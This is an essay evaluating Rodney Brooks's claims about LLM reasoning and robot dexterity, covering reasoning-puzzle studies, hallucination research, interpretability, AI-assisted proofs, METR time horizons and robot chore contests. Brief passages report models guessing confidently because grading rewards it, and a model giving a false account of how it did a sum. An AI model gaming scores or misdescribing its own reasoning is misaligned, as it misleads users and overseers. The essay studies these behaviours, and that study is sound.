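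Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves, and with more disks their accuracy fell to nearly zero. They also wrote less working at that stage, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. In another puzzle, where pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, Claude rarely got past four correct moves, even though the three-pair version takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. Of their results, this one fits Brooks's argument best, since it suggests that the models' success depended on how familiar a puzzle was.

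Apple's paper appeared a month after the essay, and critics of LLMs took it as proof that the models do not reason. Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in it and described it in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. However, he ran few trials, and textbooks have printed that program for decades, so writing it may depend more on memory than on reasoning.

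Lawsen's other argument is that even a tiny error rate makes a long answer likely to contain a mistake. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets *T* tokens right in a row with probability *p*^*T*. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer is entirely correct only 37% of the time. This is true, but it does not explain Apple's results. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, out of an allowance of 64,000. With a steady error rate, accuracy would also fall more gradually. A model that solved five disks 95% of the time would still solve eight disks about 66% of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same. So the models must have made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew.

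Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue struggled from four disks, mostly because they endlessly moved disks back and forth. The model did better on the river crossing once the researchers kept to solvable versions. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 correct moves. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

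Of the two most striking failures Apple reported, one was largely a mistake in the test and the other was real. Even the real one is weak evidence that LLMs cannot reason at all, because a person who tried to recite a thousand moves would probably slip too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) later described a system that gets round this failure by splitting the puzzle into single moves and choosing each move by a vote among repeated LLM answers. It solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake.

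### Definitions without use, and false statements

Another experiment is closer to Brooks's distinction between performance and competence. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues point out that an exam can test a person with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define it can nearly always use it. The researchers asked seven LLMs to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the definitions were correct 94% of the time. After each correct definition, they asked the model to recognise examples of the concept, produce some, and edit others to fit. On a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than guessing, the error rates were 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40 respectively. In one case, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly but then completed a poem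 with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

A person who behaved like this would seem very strange, and the result supports Brooks's warning against inferring wide ability from one good answer. It doesn't support the claim that the models only produce fluent words, since they applied the concepts much better than chance. Six of the seven models were ordinary chat models without DeepSeek-R1's long training on checkable problems.

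Brooks's claim that LLMs do not know true from false conflates whether a model holds any information about what is true with whether its answers reflect that information. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones about 75% of the time, so those models held some information about what was true.

Why, then, do models state falsehoods so confidently? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), give two reasons. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a network can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The other reason is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or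 "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of success beats an admission of ignorance. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

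OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini answered almost every question on a test of obscure facts and got 75% of them wrong. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions and got only 26% wrong, though it answered slightly fewer correctly (22%, against 24% for o4-mini). The newer model hardly knew more, but it was much better at not answering when it didn't know. At least on this test, a large part of the problem came from how developers had trained and graded the models, whereas Brooks treats false statements as a consequence of what LLMs are.

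### Looking inside a model

Some of the best evidence against the claim that language models "only" predict words came out five weeks before the essay. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute network to imitate the model using parts that mostly respond to one recognisable idea each, such as "Texas" or "words rhyming with *it*". They then followed how activity in one part raised or lowered activity in others, and checked the result by switching the corresponding patterns on or off in the real model.

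When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the pattern for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is a two-step inference whose middle step never appears in the text. A network that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not have changed its answer this way.

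The researchers also studied how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had the word "rabbit" active before it began the second line, and wrote a line that led up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model still produced one token at a time, but it chose those tokens to reach a word several steps ahead.

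Some of the study's findings also support Brooks. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined them. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. So an LLM's account of its own reasoning can be a plausible story copied from human text, even when the answer is right. The researchers also found that the model declines to answer by default, and that recognising a name switches this off. If the model recognises the name but knows little about the person, it may make something up.

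The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and its substitute network imitates the real one imperfectly. The cases they published were ones where the method worked. Those cases are enough to show that multi-step inference happens inside at least one LLM, but not how often it happens.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

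When Brooks wrote his essay, no LLM had settled a well-known open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model was the first to do so, in May 2026. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven and the most famous of all, was solved in November.

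The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for large enough *s*. Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. The places where it equals zero govern how the prime numbers are spread. Some of these zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that, as of August 2026, Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made progress on a related problem. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of a weaker version called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalisation to a wider family of functions.

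Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how the work was divided. By this account, Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting for trying this on the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He thought one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and nobody else can confirm his account of the division of work, though the correctness of the proof does not depend on it.

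He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what came before. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out that day that people still had to make sure the theorem in the code was the one they cared about. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers did this within a day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

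The wording of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where specialists had already vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. They then exported the bare proof, so that hidden instructions in the original code could not interfere, and checked it with several programs written by different people in different languages. Two of these programs come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

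The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland logged his checks of the proof in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. A third stopped at five modules because they exceeded its default step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The proof could be wrong only if all these programs missed the same error.

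Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Alpöge's attempt at a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that this proof falls short because a proof should be something people can share and learn from. Their objection is serious, but it concerns what mathematics gains from such work. Brooks's claim is about whether an LLM can get from premises to a conclusion by valid steps, and an argument can be valid even if it is too long to read.

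Lean can reject bad steps in a proof but cannot suggest good ones, and a system without a strong sense of which steps would lead somewhere could guess forever without assembling a proof of this length. This counts against a possible defence of Brooks, that the LLM only produced likely-looking code and the proof succeeded because Lean rejected whatever was wrong. Mathematicians have also been able to read some of the other proofs. Several number theorists have worked through the one for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof connected ideas from the literature in ways that the literature had not.

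OpenAI's other results from October are, if anything, harder to reconcile with the essay. They include a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It holds, roughly, that waves can focus very intensely but only briefly, so they are usually far less concentrated than at their peak. People proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October by constructing a new auxiliary differential equation, and that a Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. The local smoothing conjecture also implies two other famous conjectures.

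In the same announcement, OpenAI said its system had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any program needs to solve a basic type of logic problem. Lean also confirmed this result. Experts generally believed the hypothesis and hundreds of papers assume it, so a system that could only continue text in the likeliest way would have produced text that supported it.

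### How long a task a model can finish

Proofs are spectacular but unusual, and METR's "time horizon" measures progress on more ordinary work, most of it software. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work in human hours, and the model may finish much sooner.

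METR first published the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An increase from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months is nearly five doublings, or about one every four months, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

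Brooks's essay discusses exponential trends only for humanoids and does not address this exponential argument about generative AI. He could reply that a good fit to past data does not guarantee that a trend will continue, as his iPod curve showed. That would be a fair warning about 2028, but it would not support his claim about what the models can do now, since the 27 hours are a measurement.

The measure also has a weakness that Brooks would recognise, since succeeding half the time is not good enough for most work. Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), suggested a simple model in which an AI is equally likely to fail in each successive stretch of a task. Its chance of finishing is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the AI's 50% horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take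 a person up to about 23 minutes. It would be 99.9% reliable, the first of the thresholds Brooks sets for robots, only on tasks of up to about two minutes. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data behind the model, but they show how a system that astonishes a researcher who can try again can seem useless to someone who needs it to work every time.

### Boxing the models in

By the start of 2026, Brooks had moved to a more defensible position. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he writes that an LLM responds to a question with "something that sounds like an answer" rather than an answer. He describes asking ChatGPT how to adapt some of his own software to a new Apple chip. It gave detailed instructions for library calls whose names looked exactly right, but none of the calls existed. He predicts that in the decade to 2036, developers will surround LLMs with "lots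 of mechanism to keep them boxed in" and companies will compete over those mechanisms. He cites coding assistants as a great example, with "real progress" in a field he calls high impact but narrow.

Much of what has happened since fits this forecast. Lean and the voting system that solved the million-move puzzle are both boxes in his sense. Coding assistants work well partly because a programmer can run the code and see whether it fails.

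Brooks writes that more training does not necessarily make LLMs better, whereas boxing them in does. The evidence is against him. The proof checker Lean was just as available in August 2026, when Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, as in November, when it could. A checker can reject bad answers, but the model still has to produce a good one. The reinforcement learning that made models better at code and mathematics was itself more training, with the checker used as part of the training process.

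The claim that no LLM can reason was already doubtful in May 2025, after the Anthropic study and the first models trained on checkable problems, and as of December 2026 it is false. The claim that LLMs only predict likely words is also false, unless "likely" is defined broadly enough to include a proof that contradicts what most experts had written. The claim about truth is partly right, because models have some information about what is true but do not use it dependably.

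Language models' abilities remain uneven. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It had failed to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Human forecasters were also wrong, but few were as confident. Williams raises the possibility that AI will go on solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. It is too early to rule that out, because the strongest results all come from fields where a program can check whether an answer is right. In law, by contrast, a database can confirm that the precedents in a brief exist, but a lawyer still has to judge whether they support the argument.

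## Tests of whether robots can learn to use their hands

LLMs can practise on millions of problems that a program marks automatically, but robots have to practise on real plates and shirts. The web is little help because hardly anyone writes down how to hold a wet pan, so companies record people doing chores. A footnote in the essay raises the fear that, because these recordings leave out touch, they will not produce dexterity, the ability to grasp, turn and use varied objects with the hands. Brooks argued this in full less than five months later in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*.

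### Why touch differs from sound, pictures and text

Makers of humanoids promise a machine that can take over any manual job without changes to the workplace, which would require hands about as good as a person's. Engineers have worked on the problem since at least 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that slide together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

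Companies now hope that learning from data will succeed where geometry and mathematics did not, as it did in speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs. Brooks calls those three successes spectacular, but argues that in each case engineers had already converted the raw signal into a form that suited learning.

A speech recogniser usually learns from processed sound rather than the raw output of a microphone. A program typically samples the sound 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, and measures the energy in different frequency bands. Much of this processing came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs in order to understand it.

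For images, a program arranges the camera's stream of numbers in a grid, so that neighbouring points stay next to each other. A convolutional network then applies the same small set of weights at every position, which lets it recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima, who introduced this design in the 1970s, took the idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. An LLM receives text as tokens, of which there are roughly 50,000 for English, and converts each into a list of numbers that reflect how writers use it. GPT-2 used 768 numbers per token, and GPT-3 used 12,288.

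People have long been able to record sounds and pictures and replay them elsewhere, but they have no way to do this with what a hand feels. Brooks concludes that companies are collecting the wrong data. In September 2025 the humanoid maker Figure announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla's workers were folding T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras.

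Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Training gives them a policy, a rule that chooses the robot's action based on its current sensor readings. He suspects that people instead follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go. In January 2026 he wrote that he was confident of both points for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of a third point, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

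The argument from history is weaker than it looks. An LLM learns its lists of numbers in training, and engineers choose only their length. Since 2020, many image networks have dropped convolution and learned from plain patches of the picture. Brooks also says that LLMs became fluent without the experience of the world beyond text that everyone had expected them to need. A commenter on the September essay suggested that if a model can master language without the senses people use to learn it, enough video might make a robot dexterous. The same commenter pointed out that nobody has an internet's worth of dexterity data.

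### What people lose without touch

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch units (nerve fibres with their endings), according to *Properties of cutaneous mechanoreceptors in the human hand related to touch sensation* (1984). *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* cites estimates that they are densest at the fingertips, with up to 241 per square centimetre, compared with about 58 in the palm.

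These units come in four types. Two adapt quickly and respond mainly to change, such as vibration or the feel of a fine texture. The other two adapt slowly and respond to lasting contact, such as pressure and edges. *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans* explains that one of the slow types also registers the strength and direction of a force, including the force of a grip.

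Brooks wrote in May 2025 that at least 18 families of neurons are involved in touch, but in September he put the number at fifteen. His September account draws on a magazine article about the Harvard neurobiologist David Ginty. Ginty counts 18 types, "maybe more", according to an extract in (Roughly) Daily's *Touch has a memory*, so the May figure matches the source better. Those 18 types are for the whole body and include neurons for cold, painful heat and the position of the limbs. Ginty thinks there might be 50 or 60 types if differences in the shape of the neurons' endings also count.

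Other teams have counted different numbers of sensory neuron types. *Leveraging deep single-soma RNA sequencing to explore the neural basis* (2024) identified 16 in human tissue. A newer atlas, based on more than 53,000 neurons from 126 people, has 22, according to The Transmitter's *‘Unprecedented’ dorsal root ganglion atlas captures 22 types of human sensory neurons*. The exact number hardly affects the argument, because a robot needs information about contact but doesn't have to get it from the same kinds of sensor as a human.

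Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes seven seconds to get a match out of a box and light it. In the second, she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles when turning a match between her fingers. She eventually lights it, but takes four times as long.

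A robotics researcher commenting as Oliver drew a different lesson. The woman had handled things by touch all her life, he wrote, yet she needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. He expected that with more practice she would do about equally well with and without touch.

Research on a person with lasting loss of feeling makes that doubtful. An object held between two fingertips slips unless

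grip force ≥ *m*(*g* + *a*) ÷ 2μ,

where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *a* is the hand's upward acceleration and μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ at 0.5, a 200-gram object needs a grip of about 2 newtons when held still and about 3 when the hand accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared. Healthy people tighten and loosen their grip in time with such movements. *How predictive is grip force control in the complete absence* compared three of them with G.L., who had lived for a long time without any feeling of touch or movement. G.L. moved the object with similar accelerations but gripped it much harder than necessary, and did not match the grip to the direction of movement.

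Gripping too hard works for a hammer but not for a ripe peach. G.L. is only one subject and cannot show what everyone would do, but G.L. had had far more than 20 seconds to adapt. *Fast and accurate edge orientation processing during object manipulation* reports that cold or nerve damage can also numb the fingertips enough to make fine work impossible.

Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that Stenger works as a law clerk, and that videos show a dexterity very different from what factories and nursing require. That is a fair objection to companies that promise to replace any manual worker, but a robot could be useful with much less dexterity than that promise requires.

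### How a robot learns from demonstrations

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works closely with Brooks at Robust.AI, describes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* how robots learned to fold laundry. A person controls the robot remotely, often by moving an identical robot that the first one follows, and repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings.

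For each moment, the recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the movement that the operator made. The network predicts a movement from the images and positions. In the simplest version, training adjusts its weights to reduce

error = average over all moments of (predicted movement − operator's movement)².

A robot that learns the average of its operators' movements can fail when there are several good ways to do something. If operators reach round a cup on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average movement goes straight into the cup. Many recent systems avoid this by starting with a random movement and refining it in steps until it resembles one an operator might have made, so the robot reaches round either the left or the right.

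A vision-language-action model uses the same method but starts with a network already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Because the network can already recognise a teapot and link it to the word, it mainly has to learn how to move from the robot data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is one such model. The start-up Physical Intelligence has built several, including π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7. Physical Intelligence first trains a model on recordings of many tasks, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a small set of recordings of one task.

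Small mistakes build up over a long task, as they do when an LLM writes a long answer. Training a robot by imitation makes this worse, because most recordings show the task going well. A robot that drifts off course then has no example to follow. Developers can add recordings of recoveries, or let the robot practise. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a version of π0.6 that uses reinforcement learning to improve its success rate and speed.

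In September 2025 Holson listed four limits of learning from demonstration. Operators had no good way to feel the forces at the robot's wrists, they could do little with its fingers except open and close them, the hands had no sense of touch, and precision was about 1 to 3 centimetres. Robots can handle towels and T-shirts despite these limits because the cloth needs little force, a simple pinch will hold it, and a camera can show whether the pinch worked.

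Holson also noted exceptions, including a Toyota training rig with force control and Meta's work on cameras inside robot fingers. Brooks describes another, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, parallel to the operator's hand and about 10 centimetres away. The robot's fingers copy the operator's, and sensors in its fingers and palm record what they touch. Brooks first wrote that the device also stimulated the operator's fingertips and palm, but he added a correction after a reader's question led him to check with Agrawal. Operators feel the forces at the joints, but the device does not actively stimulate their skin.

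This work won the best paper award at a workshop in May 2025, the same month Brooks wrote that "no-one is collecting rich touch data". He was wrong about academic laboratories but may have been right about the large companies, of which only Figure and Tesla were saying what they collected.

### Holson's fifteen chores

Holson was disappointed by a robot competition that featured kickboxing, so he proposed a contest of chores instead. It has five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. He chose tasks he thought would need new techniques.

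| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | Self-closing pull door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog waste bag | Peel an orange by hand |
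| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

The robot had to work without a human operator and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. Entrants had to send an uncut video at normal speed, and the first to succeed won the medal. Brooks cited the list in his September essay as fifteen things that any eight-year-old can do. When a reader suggested that slow robots might still be useful, Brooks replied that speed was not the issue, because current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period."

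Physical Intelligence had taught its robots most of the fifteen tasks by December. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model based on π0.6 separately for each task, with less than nine hours of recordings in most cases. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the work, counting partly finished attempts. The company then fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without the earlier training on robot data. That model never succeeded and completed only 9% of the work.

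Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives the usual count of 11 tasks out of 15, which is slightly generous. It includes the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence does not claim that task because the rules forbid tools. The count also includes the key task, in which the robot picked the key up from a table, although Holson had asked for a key ring to be dropped into its hand. A strict count excludes both tasks, leaving nine. Two other teams each completed one of the remaining tasks. IHMC Robotics got a robot through the round-knob door in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled the socks.

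Holson had thought the hardest tasks might take a year to eighteen months. He had expected the window cleaning and peanut butter tasks to require force feedback, and the key and sock tasks to require hands with many fingers. The robots had only pincers and cameras. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

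Brooks was wrong about these tasks too. Calling the grasping in humanoid videos a first draft was fair in May 2025, but by the end of the year his flat statement about what current approaches could learn was no longer true. But the robots that disproved it did not have human-like hands. Physical Intelligence could not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Its results therefore support learning from demonstration more than they support building humanoids.

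A contest that rewards the first success can show that a robot is able to do a task, but not how reliably it does it. At a 52% success rate per task, a robot would complete three such tasks in a row only 14% of the time. Brooks's first reliability threshold for robots is 99.9%. To be 95% confident that a robot meets it, its makers would need at least about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a robot with exactly 99.9% reliability would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

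Other companies are already catching up. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era said its robot had peeled an orange without a tool 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The company said its robot also unlocked a door 25% faster and learned to turn a sock inside out from 32% less data.

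Holson set a harder round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several readers had complained that robots could pass the cleaning tasks by waving a sponge, so he now asks robots to wipe up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue. Other tasks, which need speed or finger control, include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and sorting a hand of cards while holding it. He describes the current level as "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer."

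### Seeing a force instead of feeling it

When Holson visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots have no force sensors. Instead, they have a camera on each wrist, close to the fingers. When a robot grips something, the camera shows the rubber on the fingers bending and the object giving way. When the robot spreads peanut butter on bread, the camera shows the knife dipping and the bread flattening.

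A soft fingertip behaves roughly like a spring, for which

force = stiffness × distance it bends.

Suppose a fingertip bends 1 millimetre for every newton of force (about the weight of a small apple), and the camera can detect a bend of a fifth of a millimetre. A network could then in principle estimate force to within a fifth of a newton, which would be accurate enough for many kitchen jobs, including holding the 200-gram object above without crushing it.

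Cameras have limits that more training cannot remove. The Pacinian corpuscles in the hand respond to vibrations of around 130 cycles a second. A camera needs more than two pictures per cycle to capture a vibration, so it would need more than 260 a second, and ordinary video has 30 or 60. A camera also cannot see inside a pocket. Brooks gives the example of reaching into his bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the one he wants. Most of Holson's first fifteen tasks let the robot watch what it is doing and take its time, so success at them is weak evidence that it could work quickly or without seeing its hands.

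A reader of the September essay argued that robots could replace touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks replied that he had nothing against those and was saying only that the ordinary colour cameras Tesla and Figure were relying on would not be enough. Another reader agreed that robots need rich touch and force sensors, but thought the computation would quickly follow once someone built the "armature". Brooks answered that this would not work if it meant doing all the sensing in the motors, because some of it has to be in the skin. His claim about cameras is narrower than the one in his title, but Physical Intelligence's results still count against it, because the company's robots managed with cameras alone.

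Oliver suggested that soft hands could be another way round the problem. In his own research, they manipulated objects for long periods with no sensing, because the material adapted to the shape of the object. Brooks partly agrees. He wrote in January 2026 that it may be possible to train suction grippers on visual data alone, since the soft cup and the vacuum do most of the adjusting, though he limits this to specialised tools. But much the same reasoning applies to a pincer with rubber fingers, and Physical Intelligence used pincers for tasks involving windows, sandwiches and socks.

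None of this shows that touch is useless to robots. The best test would train one robot on the same tasks with and without touch sensors. In its comparison, Physical Intelligence removed the earlier robot training rather than a sensor, so the result doesn't show how far above 52% the robots would have got with touch. Holson says touch sensors are much worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. A company might therefore choose cameras even if touch would help.

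### New objects, new robots and unfamiliar homes

The 52% figure is for tasks that the robots had practised. Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He estimated that each step towards wider ability takes about ten times as much data. If nine hours of recordings teach a robot one task in one place, two steps would bring the total for that task to 900 hours. At that rate, 100,000 hours would cover only about 110 tasks.

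Developers have started to collect data on that scale. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a paper on Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements. Physical Intelligence's comparison also suggests that recordings of one task help a model learn others, because the nine hours were of little use without the earlier training on other tasks. The estimate of 110 tasks assumes no such benefit. The company also reported in December 2025 that its models become able to learn from videos of people as the models are scaled up. If so, Figure and Tesla's bet on such videos looks better than Brooks allowed, provided that the model has first learned from plenty of robot data.

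Physical Intelligence released its π0.7 model in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) describes "first signs" that the model can combine skills from different tasks to do something it was never trained on. The company's engineers tested it on a two-armed industrial robot for which they had no recordings of folding. It folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, as The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports. Experienced remote operators did about equally well on their first attempts with that robot. The transfer from one robot body to another is impressive, but remote operators also have a limited sense of touch, so matching them does not put the robot level with a person folding a shirt by hand.

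The same model partly addresses Brooks's complaint that robots learn the wrong thing. While the robot works, a second network generates pictures of the next subgoal, and the main model moves the robot towards that subgoal. This gives the robot something like the staged plan Brooks thinks people follow, though no part of the plan depends on touch.

An experiment with an air fryer shows how much a model like π0.7 can still depend on people. The robot succeeded 5% of the time in an early attempt, and 95% of the time after the researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain*. The model could evidently already make the necessary movements, but a person had to work out how to explain the task. That fits Brooks's rule that most successful AI products have a human somewhere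 in the loop. π0.7 also could not make toast from a single request, although it could if someone talked it through the steps.

An unfamiliar home is harder still because the furniture, lighting and objects are all new. Two weeks before Brooks published his May essay, Physical Intelligence presented π0.5 as a model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. Brooks expects much more than this of a household robot. In January 2026 he pointed out that four-year-olds can enter a strange house, open doors with unfamiliar handles, and close them safely. He said no laboratory had shown a home robot that could get around a cluttered house and cope with even a single step.

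Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He had not expected a robot to do anything useful in a human space so soon, even as a demonstration. He thinks the biggest remaining obstacles are reliability and safety.

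## Calculations of whether robots can become cheap as computers did

Even a reliable and dexterous robot would replace few workers if an hour of its labour cost more than an hour of theirs. Brooks argues that robots will not become cheap the way computers did, because engineers cannot keep halving the size of a machine that lifts real loads the way they kept halving the number of electrons in a circuit. Holding up a 10-kilogram box takes 98 newtons of force with any technology, and the robot's motors, gears and limbs must be strong enough to supply it. He thinks the size and price of robots might fall fourfold at most.

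### From size to price

He is right about the force. The weak step is the last one, which treats a robot's price as proportional to its size.

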